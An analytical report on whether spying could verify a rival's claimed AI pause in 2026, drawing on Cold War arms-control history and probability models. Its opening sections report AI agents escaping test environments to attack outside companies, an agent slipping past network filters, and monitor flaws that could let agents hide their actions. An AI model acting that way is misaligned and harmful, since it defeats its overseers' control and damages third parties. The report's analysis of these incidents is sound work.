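# State espionage as a check on a rival's claimed AI pause

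## What a claimed AI pause is and why a rival would want to check it

An AI pause is a halt to some part of building or using advanced artificial intelligence. It can be as small as one company stopping one type of training for two weeks, or as large as the stop to all advanced development that some politicians now call for. A claimed pause is a public statement that such a halt is under way. People outside the company usually have little other evidence of the pause.

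During 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced several pauses, and its American competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspended part of its training too. The United States competes with China for the lead in AI, and neither government has the right to inspect company data centres in the other's country. Each can still attempt verification, which means judging from evidence whether another party is doing what it said it would do. Informal verification is verification by a state that has no agreed right to inspect. It draws on public statements and on unilateral collection, which means gathering intelligence without the watched side's consent, by satellite, interception, computer intrusion or human sources.

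There is no public evidence that a state has spied on an AI laboratory to check a pause rather than to steal from it. Governments may do this without disclosing it. For now, arguments about whether such checking would work have to rely on the history of arms control, formal models and proposals.

### What a developer can stop

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. In the first stage, pretraining, computers run huge quantities of text through the model and adjust the weights as they go. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as finding a fact or writing a program, and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. The trained weights are in effect a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model on suitable machines without repeating the training. Running a model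 is called inference. It includes answering customers' questions and the work of agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser and work on their own for minutes or hours.

Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, that OpenAI had around 500,000 of these chips at the start of 2025 and that one very large pretraining run would use at least 200,000 of them. Another estimate put inference at 44% of the company's compute. The totals are old for this field, but with that split a company that stopped every training run would still have nearly half of its compute in use, which matters to anyone watching from outside.

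A developer can pause at several points along this path. It can hold back the release of a finished model, though the weights exist and staff may be using them. It can stop one kind of training and continue the rest. It can stop internal use, as OpenAI did with a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes suspending access after limited use by staff revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. Or it can stop all frontier work, meaning work on its most capable systems. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to impose something like this last kind of pause on the whole industry, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

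Of these, only a pause in releases is easy to see from outside, because releases are public. The others would halt work done on the company's own machines.

### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, along with four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI published its main account of the pause that followed the attacks, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it had stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold, it said, and many jobs involving Astra, a model it had not yet released, were waiting to move to more secure environments.

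Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. In September OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". An outsider could confirm almost none of this. The August post described the two-week stop in the past tense, so a foreign analyst who read it had no chance to look for the pause while it was happening. ChatGPT kept working throughout, as one would expect whether or not the training had stopped.

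The September pause was wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to be searching an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, notes that public services kept running.

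Even under this fairly broad formula, OpenAI set the boundary of the pause, since it decides which models count as its most capable. It also controlled when the pause would end. The company told reporters it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

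That pause has ended. On 23 October OpenAI said that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company counts the pause as 11 days long, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count puts the start of the pause on the day of the incident, five days before the announcement. An analyst in Beijing who relied only on public statements would have been right about whether OpenAI was training on about six of the 33 days from the start of the pause to the 23 October statement. For the first five days the analyst would have thought that training was continuing, and for the last 22 that it was still paused. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

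A developer's computers can stay quite busy during a sincere pause, because safety work takes compute. During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found real weaknesses, which OpenAI then fixed. In August, OpenAI said its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported. A foreign government that has not been invited in will find the company even harder to check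 than these reviewers did.

Anthropic's halt was narrower, and fewer details of it are public. The company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had got out of a test environment and reached real systems. Two of the affected companies had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its RL training environments and suspended training it considered non-essential. Outsiders cannot tell which environments it froze or what training it counts as essential.

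### What a rival has to tell apart

Suppose Chinese officials read OpenAI's September statement on the day it came out. The simplest and most likely reading is that the company really had stopped what it said it had stopped. The announcement followed an embarrassing failure that OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent, and in August the company had said its new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A suspicious reader would answer that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down at the time, so OpenAI could benefit from appearing restrained.

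Or the pause may be partial. OpenAI described its own August pause that way, so a rival can suspect this without assuming bad faith. The rival would find it hard to judge whether the work that matters is continuing. OpenAI said that its smaller runs would test model behaviour and validate safeguards before the largest run went ahead, but those runs might well also teach its researchers how to improve the largest run.

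Work may also continue elsewhere. A pause at OpenAI does not bind Anthropic, any other American developer, or the host state (the state in whose territory the pausing developer works). That state could run its own programme or ask another company to take over. Nothing public suggests that this happened in 2026. But a rival government presumably cares about what the United States as a whole can do, and a truthful statement from one company covers only part of that. A host state may also not know or control what its developers are doing, which would make its own assurances less reliable.

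Finally, the developer may already have the capability and be holding it back. Stopping training does not affect existing weights. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Eleven days later OpenAI had still not released Astra, and was going ahead with some of its training and evaluation under stricter security. A foreign government that feared cyberattack would have more reason to worry about that model than about the next training run. It could know about Astra because OpenAI chose to write about it. If a developer kept such a model secret, outsiders would struggle to tell that it existed.

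These cases overlap. In August, OpenAI had both a partial pause and a withheld model, and said so. A rival should therefore ask what a pause covers and whether the developer is withholding a model, as well as whether work has stopped.

### What a wrong guess costs

A state judging a rival's claimed pause can make two kinds of error, which arms control calls missed violations and false alarms. A missed violation is finding the other side compliant when it is cheating, and a false alarm is finding it cheating when it is complying. "Violation" is a strong word when there is no signed agreement, but the errors do the same kind of harm as in arms control.

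If the rival misses a violation, it will have slowed down, or at least not sped up, while the other side kept going, and it may then face a model it cannot counter. After a false alarm, the rival races against a competitor that has really stopped. The pausing side falls behind and learns that restraint gained it nothing, so it will probably not pause again. The rival is also now approaching whatever danger prompted the pause faster than before.

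Whether a rival should act as if a pause is real depends on how likely the pause is to be false and how much harm each kind of error would do. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the probability that the pause is false, *M* the loss from a missed violation and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Acting as if the pause were real has an expected loss of *pM*, and acting as if it were false has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. The rival does better to act as if the pause were real only when *p* is below *F*/(*F* + *M*). If both errors are equally bad, this threshold is 50%. If a missed violation is nine times worse, the threshold is 10%, and the rival needs strong evidence that the pause is real before acting as if it were. Intelligence helps with this decision only if it can move *p* across the threshold.

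Much of the public disagreement in September was in effect about the sizes of *M* and *F*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace and for teams of evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On that view *F* is very large, because a false alarm throws away the extra time. President Trump took nearly the opposite position, saying that a slowdown would let China catch up and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports. If second place is worth nothing, *M* is enormous and almost no pause is worth believing. Later that month Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to the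 Los Angeles Times.

Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei's essay had given Chinese readers some grounds for this response, since it also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the United States and the world. An official who reads that warning alongside the call to slow down can reasonably suspect that the slowdown is meant to preserve an American lead. Public statements are a poor guide to what either government believes in private, but neither government said in response that it would slow down if the other did.

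### Where the US–China talks stand

An agreement could reduce the need to guess, and the US and Chinese governments have started to talk. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that they had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would set up a regular AI dialogue, with its next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

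The incident channel comes closest to a tool for checking claims, but it is only a hotline that lets one government question the other. It does not help the government asking decide whether to believe the answer. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the channel's value also depends on what counts as an incident (a stolen model, for instance) and on who sits at each end.

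Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that the two countries would still compete, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that none of the written statements from the meeting include the agreement on military decisions. That same week, the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. On the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

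None of the reports from Shenzhen mentions a promise by either state to limit training AI models or to let the other check. The two leaders are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told the AFP news agency before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, a government that wants to check a rival's pause will have to do it without the rival's permission.

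## What the Cold War powers let each other watch, and what they did not

Checking on a rival without its permission was normal for most of the Cold War. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could send inspectors to the other's missile bases until the late 1980s, so each relied on its own intelligence services. Moscow at first treated American surveillance as a hostile act. By 1972 the two governments had signed treaties that protected satellites and other remote sensors from interference, but they never gave spies the same protection.

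### How satellites became acceptable

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph it from the air, but Soviet leaders refused. The United States flew over Soviet territory anyway with the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960 on its way over missile installations. The US secretary of state publicly defended the flights, saying his government would be failing in its duty if it did not take "such measures as are possible unilaterally" against surprise attack (quoted in Christopher Baker, *Tolerance of International Espionage*, 2003).

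According to *Technology and politics*, a mid-1980s study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), American officials expected the same anger over satellites and tried to head it off. They advertised the peaceful uses of photographing the Earth from orbit. In 1961 the Kennedy administration stopped officials from talking publicly about what the satellites could see, which spared Soviet leaders some embarrassment. The US military also began work on an anti-satellite weapon, partly so that it could retaliate if the Soviets attacked a satellite. Meanwhile, the two sides argued over whether space was legally like the high seas, open to everyone, as the Americans said, or whether the space above the Soviet Union was Soviet airspace, as the Soviets claimed.

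In 1963 the Soviet Union dropped its objection and never explained why. SIPRI thinks the most likely reason is that Soviet leaders saw they could use satellites themselves to watch the United States and follow wars and crises elsewhere. The timing probably helped, since the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened both governments. American silence probably helped too, and it lasted until President Carter admitted in 1978 that the United States was photographing Soviet territory from space.

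Satellite surveillance was an early case of tolerated monitoring, in which the watched side knows about the surveillance and does not obstruct it. Nobody wrote down its limits. As late as 1979, a Soviet article on space law held that satellite surveillance became unlawful once it went beyond checking a treaty. Both countries also kept developing anti-satellite weapons, although using them in peacetime would have been an act of aggression.

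### The clauses of 1972

In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev met in Moscow and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which limited offensive missiles. Negotiators had looked hard for limits they could check without entering the other country, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a history from the Atomic Archive. Many of the limits therefore applied to objects large enough to photograph. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas, later cut to one, with at most 100 launchers in each.

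Article XII of the treaty covers monitoring. Its first clause commits each side to check compliance by "national technical means", meaning its own remote sensors, such as satellites and listening stations. Each side must use them in line with generally recognised principles of international law. Satellites in orbit met that condition, but a U-2 spy plane flying over Siberia would not have.

The second clause forbids each side from interfering with the other's technical means when they operate within the law. Jamming or shooting at a satellite used to check compliance with the treaty would be a breach.

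The third clause barred both sides from deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but it did not require them to change their existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A factory that had always assembled missiles indoors could continue to do so, but building a new roof to hide launchers from satellites would break the rule. Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats all three clauses almost word for word.

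The two governments never defined national technical means, although they defined much less important terms in detail. American negotiators did not want to list secret systems, and anything they left off a list might have lost its protection. Americans usually explain the Soviet position by saying that Moscow would not accept US listening posts in third countries as legitimate. Leaving the term vague let both sides add new sensors without renegotiating. But it also left any method that one side did not recognise without clear protection, and each side kept the right to obstruct military spying unrelated to the treaty.

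The treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where the two governments could raise suspicions in private and volunteer information to reassure each other. The commission could not inspect sites or rule on who was right.

### Missile telemetry

A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, back to its designers. The United States collected telemetry from Soviet tests with antennas on land, ships and satellites. It helped analysts work out a missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, which the SALT II treaty of 1979 was meant to control. It also helped them estimate the missile's accuracy, which no treaty limited and Soviet commanders had good reason to keep secret.

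The Soviets began to encrypt their telemetry in the mid-1970s, after their spies learned how much American satellites could pick up. In SALT II the two sides compromised by allowing each to encrypt its telemetry except where this impeded verification. They did not agree on what "impeded" meant, and the United States never ratified the treaty, so the rule had no legal force. The American side had not asked for a total ban on encryption. The CIA wanted one because it had spent heavily on satellites that encryption could make useless, but some in the armed forces wanted to be able to encrypt telemetry from their own tests.

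SIPRI suggests that the Soviets found satellite photography easier to tolerate because they could do little about it. Stopping a satellite meant attacking it, and hiding large weapons from one required elaborate and often unreliable camouflage. Telemetry was easier to hide. An engineer could combine the signal with a random key used only once, and no computer could read it without the key. A state could also record the data on a tape inside the missile and recover the tape after the flight.

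When American officials complained in the SCC, their Soviet counterparts reportedly asked which data the United States needed and which of it was encrypted. The question was reasonable, but the Americans could not safely answer it, because a full answer would have shown how they collected and analysed the signals and where their coverage was poor. The talks did not resolve the complaint, and in January 1984 President Reagan included encryption in a list of alleged Soviet violations that he sent to Congress.

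The encryption was weak evidence of cheating. A state would encrypt its telemetry to hide a forbidden missile, but it would do the same to hide the accuracy of a permitted one. SIPRI also points out that conspicuous encryption would have been a clumsy way to cover up a violation because it was bound to attract attention.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new radars for early warning of missile attack only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inside a country might also direct interceptor missiles, so a radar's location was a visible sign of its purpose.

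In July 1983 American analysts found a huge unfinished radar near Abalakovo, in the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center, which studied satellite pictures for the US government, described it six months later in *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984). The site was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, and the antenna faced north-east across Siberia. The analysts compared the unfinished buildings with four similar radars and estimated that construction had been under way for two to two and a half years. The receiver building would be about 86 metres high.

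The United States had satellites, a treaty that protected them and a strong interest in finding this sort of building, yet it missed a Soviet radar taller than a 20-storey tower for about two years. Cloud and long winter nights delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. That delay was far longer than OpenAI's September pause, which lasted 11 days.

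The analysts also tried to work out what the radar was for. Its antenna leaned back 20 degrees, like those of known Soviet early-warning radars. The radars that managed missile defence around Moscow leaned 25 degrees, and a guidance radar under construction near the city leaned 30. The centre concluded that the new radar was for early warning, but other American officials insisted that it was meant to direct a future missile defence. The site was illegal even if the radar was for early warning, because such radars had to stand on the border. Analysts could therefore prove a violation from the photographs without establishing why the Soviets had committed it.

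The US representative on the SCC, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviets to stop building the radar. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track objects in space. Ellis replied that it stood in the wrong place and pointed the wrong way to follow the launch or landing of Soviet manned spacecraft. The exchange was supposed to be confidential, but it became public because someone leaked a secret US report to the Washington Times. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) described the exchange in that newspaper.

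Soviet officials knew the American complaint was correct well before they admitted it. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Americans disputed Moscow's numerous explanations about space tracking.

In 1987 the Soviets took three members of the US Congress on a tour of the Krasnoyarsk radar site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*. The visitors thought the construction was shoddy, which did little to settle the argument. Moscow halted the work that October and offered the next summer to dismantle the radar, while still denying a violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. It also countered, in the Soviet paper *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*,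 by objecting to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland, outside US territory.

A review meeting in August 1988 ended with the United States declaring that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet radar came down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Soviet leaders' ideas for saving the building included turning it into a space research centre and giving it an international staff.

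In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally told the US secretary of state that the radar at Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar and would be dismantled. The Soviets had built it inland to save money and trouble. Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, explains the choice in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), drawing on the memoirs of two Soviet insiders. A legal site near Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for construction. The defence minister and the general staff had pushed for the cheaper site and had a cover story ready.

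A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly" violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled it. His account may explain the first denials, but it less easily explains those that came after Katayev's note.

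Six years passed between the first pictures and the admission. The evidence was about as good as satellite evidence gets, but it did not by itself change Soviet behaviour. That behaviour seems to have changed because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and Washington would not conclude one while the radar stood.

### Why a state that detects cheating may say nothing

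The United States could publicly accuse the Soviets over Krasnoyarsk without revealing much, because Moscow already knew that American satellites could photograph a large building. Proving the telemetry complaint was riskier, since the Soviets could have used the proof to improve their concealment.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to expose another state's violations but hold back because the evidence would reveal their sources and methods. The problem is worse when the source is a person. If only a dozen people have seen a document, quoting from it shows the other side where to look for the spy, who may then go to prison or die.

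Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international body that can analyse secret intelligence and act on it without publishing it. Acton (2014) similarly argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that verification depends on sharing intelligence, even though sharing is risky for both the agencies that supply it and the organisation that receives it. The SCC could not play this role because it had only two members, and in any dispute one of them was the accused. Its privacy kept secrets out of the newspapers, but any intelligence one member shared there still reached the country that might exploit it.

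A state may also keep quiet about a violation to protect the agreement. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing nuclear violations can weaken the rules by showing other states that cheating is more common than they thought, and can also make the cheating look more threatening to them. They argue that governments that understand this choose which violations to expose.

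A rival government's silence is poor evidence that nobody is cheating. If Chinese intelligence caught an American developer training during a claimed pause, Beijing might prefer to protect its source and adjust its own plans in private. Other countries would not learn of the violation, and the developer might think nobody had noticed.

### Inspectors and spies

The two powers found it much harder to accept people on their territory than satellites above it. After their test moratorium of 1958–61 ended, they negotiated over a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Soviets would accept up to three visits a year, but the Americans wanted seven.

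The difference of four visits mattered because Soviet leaders suspected that the inspectors would spy, and every visit carried that risk. This problem is known in arms control as the transparency–security trade-off, in which what proves compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal and provided for no inspections. Baker recounts that the United States monitored compliance with ground stations and aircraft outside Soviet territory, along with two specialised satellites.

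The Soviets were still denouncing the most intrusive inspections as espionage in the mid-1980s. The charge had some merit, because when later treaties allowed inspectors in, intelligence officers served on some of the teams. Host governments quietly accepted them. A host can tolerate inspectors more easily than a secret agent because it knows who they are and when they are coming, and it can escort them. This kind of monitoring, which needs the watched side's cooperation, is called agreed access.

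The two powers did not extend this tolerance to secret agents, even when their work helped both sides avoid a war. Colonel Oleg Penkovsky of the Soviet military passed missile secrets to the American and British services, including drawings of Soviet missile sites that helped American analysts make sense of U-2 photographs of Cuba during the missile crisis. The Soviet Union executed him in May 1963, the same year it stopped objecting to satellites.

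### Tolerated, but is it legal?

Christopher Baker argues that states tolerate espionage because it makes cooperation possible. He starts from functionalism, a theory that states cooperate on practical matters because it helps them meet their obligations at home. To sign a security agreement, a government needs some confidence that the other side will keep it. Its own monitoring and the other side's declarations provide part of that confidence, but both have gaps. A state can prepare for a scheduled inspection. India was able to hide its preparations for a nuclear test from American satellites because it knew when they would pass overhead. Satellites also cannot show what is inside a closed building or what a leader intends.

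Baker thinks espionage fills some of these gaps. A government that can also spy takes less risk when it signs a treaty, and if its spies confirm what the other side has declared, it will trust the next declaration more. Spying can also help with domestic politics, because a government that could never get intrusive inspections past its own legislature can sign a treaty with weak ones and use its spies to check what those inspections miss.

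This plausibly explains why governments sign, but the Cold War record supports it less well than it first appears to. The test ban and SALT I did rest on unilateral collection, but most of it was technical, and Baker excludes technical collection from his definition of espionage. His example of what human spies could add is North Korea, which pursued nuclear weapons in secret after agreeing in 1994 to freeze its programme. He writes that better espionage might have exposed this years earlier, while there was still room for a diplomatic solution. That benefit is hypothetical, whereas in the telemetry dispute Soviet espionage did prompt the encryption that made the next treaty harder to verify.

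Lawyers also disagree about whether peacetime espionage is lawful. Baker holds that international law neither endorses nor prohibits it. In 1962 Quincy Wright, an American scholar of international relations, argued that sending agents into another country in breach of its laws violates its territorial integrity and political independence. The legal theorist Julius Stone replied that the legality depends on the method. A satellite does not enter any country's territory, so spying with one need not be illegal, and both sides gain if each can see that the other is not preparing a surprise attack.

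Lawyers on Wright's side can now cite *Nicaragua v. United States*, in which the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by supporting rebels there. The court held that an intervention can be unlawful even without force, and some lawyers conclude that stealing a state's secrets can be an unlawful intervention too. They also reject the idea that a practice becomes legal because everyone does it. They seem to be right about this, since governments may stay quiet about other countries' spies mainly because they have their own. Stone's argument works well for satellites but much less well for computer intrusion, since a hacker can, without crossing the border, take more from a country than a spy could carry out.

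Neither view would do much to protect a spy who gets caught. International courts have little power to enforce a ban on spying, and countries punish spies under their own criminal law whatever international lawyers conclude. A government checking an AI pause today could photograph data centres from orbit with little legal risk. But the United States and China have no AI agreement with a clause like Article XII, so nothing would stop the developer from hiding what it could or the host state from arresting any agents it found.

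## How intelligence services have judged whether a weapons programme had stopped

Confirming that a rival has paused is harder than finding something it has built, as American analysts had to do at Krasnoyarsk, because a source who reports nothing may have had nothing to see or may have looked in the wrong place. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear and biological weapons, and in a few cases enough has since come out to compare what their intelligence services believed with what was true. Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. Services have probably also reached correct judgments that no one outside heard about, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often services fail.

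### What a clean report is worth

As an invented example, suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival developer is secretly continuing its work during a pause. Its source is a technician who works near the developer's computers. If the pause is real, he reports "no activity" 95% of the time and raises a false alarm the other 5%, when he mistakes something innocent for training. If the pause is false, he still reports "no activity" half the time, because his employer keeps the work away from him.

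Now he reports no activity. In 1,000 situations like this one, the pause would be false in 300, and he would miss the secret work in 150 of them. It would be real in 700, and he would correctly report nothing in 665. Of these 815 reports of no activity, 150 would come from false pauses, so the government should lower its estimate that the pause is false from 30% to about 18%.

In general, let *p* again be the probability that the pause is false. Let *r* be the chance of a clean report if the pause is real, and *s* the chance of one if work is secretly continuing. After a clean report, the probability that the pause is false becomes *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

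Three clean reports from independent sources, each as reliable as the technician, would bring the estimate down to about 6%. Sources are independent if whatever fools one of them does not also tend to fool the others. If three agencies' reports all come from the same technician, they give the government no more evidence than one report would, and its estimate should stay at 18%. The government may not notice the repetition, since agencies often conceal their sources' identities even from each other.

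If the technician raises an alarm instead, the 30% estimate rises to about 81%. But a government that started at 5% should rise only to about 34%. That government believes real pauses are so common that the technician's false alarms, though rare, would outnumber his correct ones. Two reasonable governments could therefore hear the same alarm and disagree about whether it is probably true.

The technician's alarm is stronger evidence that the pause is false than his clean report is that it is real. The alarm is ten times as likely if the pause is false as if it is real, while a clean report is less than twice as likely if the pause is real as if it is false. Cancelling one alarm therefore takes between three and four independent clean reports. If a government started with a 30% probability that the pause was false, even two clean reports would leave it just above the 10% threshold that applies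 when a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Much of this depends on the technician's 50% chance of missing secret work. If he could not see that work at all, he would report nothing 95% of the time whether or not the pause was real, and a clean report would leave the estimate at 30%. A service needs to know how likely it was to detect secret work before it can conclude anything from finding none, and it often learns those odds only years later, if at all.

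### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from 31 October while it negotiated over a permanent ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the talks but not the pause. Soviet tests continued until 3 November, after which neither side tested for almost three years. No treaty bound either side, and neither had the right to inspect the other, so the moratorium resembles a claimed AI pause more closely than most nuclear arms control does.

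American officials worried mainly about underground tests, since a test in the open air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. James Fisk chaired a panel that advised the US government on a test ban in early 1961. In *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2*, he wrote that other intelligence sources had helped the US network for detecting nuclear tests by reporting roughly where and when the Soviets were preparing them. He also wrote that the agencies had no evidence of the Soviets trying to hide these tests completely. The network's good record therefore came from years in which the Soviets had apparently not tried very hard to hide their tests, and it was a weak guide to what would happen if they did.

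In the summer of 1961, President Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky for technical advice on whether to resume nuclear testing. "We do not know whether or not the USSR has conducted any clandestine tests," its members wrote in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* (July 1961). American intelligence had noticed some suspicious activity, but innocent technical work could explain it equally well. Because the Soviets could have tested underground without being detected, almost three years without a detected test was only weak evidence that they had stopped.

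The panel was more definite about how much the Soviets could cheat without being detected. A limited number of underground tests in the kiloton range (equivalent to thousands of tons of TNT) would very likely escape detection. Larger tests would cost more, teach Soviet designers less and carry a greater risk of exposure. The more the Soviets tested, the more likely they were to be exposed by ordinary intelligence work. But the panel thought three or four years of extensive secret testing could put them ahead in nuclear weapons technology. American monitoring could probably limit how much the Soviets gained by cheating, but could not establish that they were complying.

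The director of the CIA, Allen Dulles, agreed that the intelligence allowed no conclusion. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, agreed as well in *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)*, but thought it "prudent to assume" that the Soviets might have been testing since November 1958. The Pentagon wanted to resume underground tests as soon as this was politically possible, while the panel had found no test so urgent that a reasonable delay would matter. The two sides had the same evidence but disagreed about how much harm a wrong guess would do. Brown also argued that other arms agreements had become less likely, which gave the Soviets more reason to cheat. This was a reason to start from a higher probability of cheating, and it required no evidence from a Soviet test site.

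On 8 August Panofsky told Kennedy and his advisers that a party can always conceal its activities if it makes enough effort, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*. Kennedy thought the United States should clearly resume testing fairly soon, but he worried about the reaction at the United Nations. He said the government would have to emphasise the panel's findings "if we cannot prove that the Soviet Union is not testing". By the panel's account, no American agency could have proved that, even if the Soviets were keeping the moratorium.

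It was also unclear what the two sides had stopped. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the meeting that the Soviets might be setting off larger explosions in the laboratory than the Americans allowed themselves. Another adviser reported that Khrushchev had said "it all depends on what you mean by testing". After the meeting Kennedy authorised laboratory tests with a force of up to one ton of TNT. Russia's definition of a test likewise leaves out most experiments of about a ton or less, according to Norris and Cochran, who compiled a list of the 715 known Soviet tests between 1949 and 1990. If American agencies had detected one of these small Soviet experiments, they would still have had to decide whether it was a violation.

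On the evening of 30 August 1961, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that testing would resume. The US government had learned of the announcement beforehand through intelligence channels and had begun drafting a reply, which the White House released two hours after the broadcast, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviets then carried out 45 tests in 65 days. According to the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), American analysts estimated a week after the announcement that Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July, and that workers had been preparing the test sites for many months in case testing resumed. The Panofsky panel was also delivering its report in late July, and some of the suspicious activity it could not interpret may have been these preparations.

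As far as anyone knows, the Soviets had not cheated. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, reports that they observed the moratorium until the end of August 1961. Its account relies heavily on the Soviet Union's own records, which do not cover the smallest experiments. In later decades, outside experts missed some Soviet underground tests and, in some publications, mistook earthquakes and other seismic events for tests. The Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* covers both kinds of error.

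The Soviets could prepare to resume testing during a real pause, without breaking any promise, and then start on a date that suited them. This was a greater problem than secret testing, the subject of the argument in Washington. A paused AI developer would have less to prepare, since it would still have its chips, staff and weights. OpenAI resumed training in October more than three weeks before it told anyone.

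### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, along with Britain, the Soviet Union and other countries. The convention banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but provided for no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

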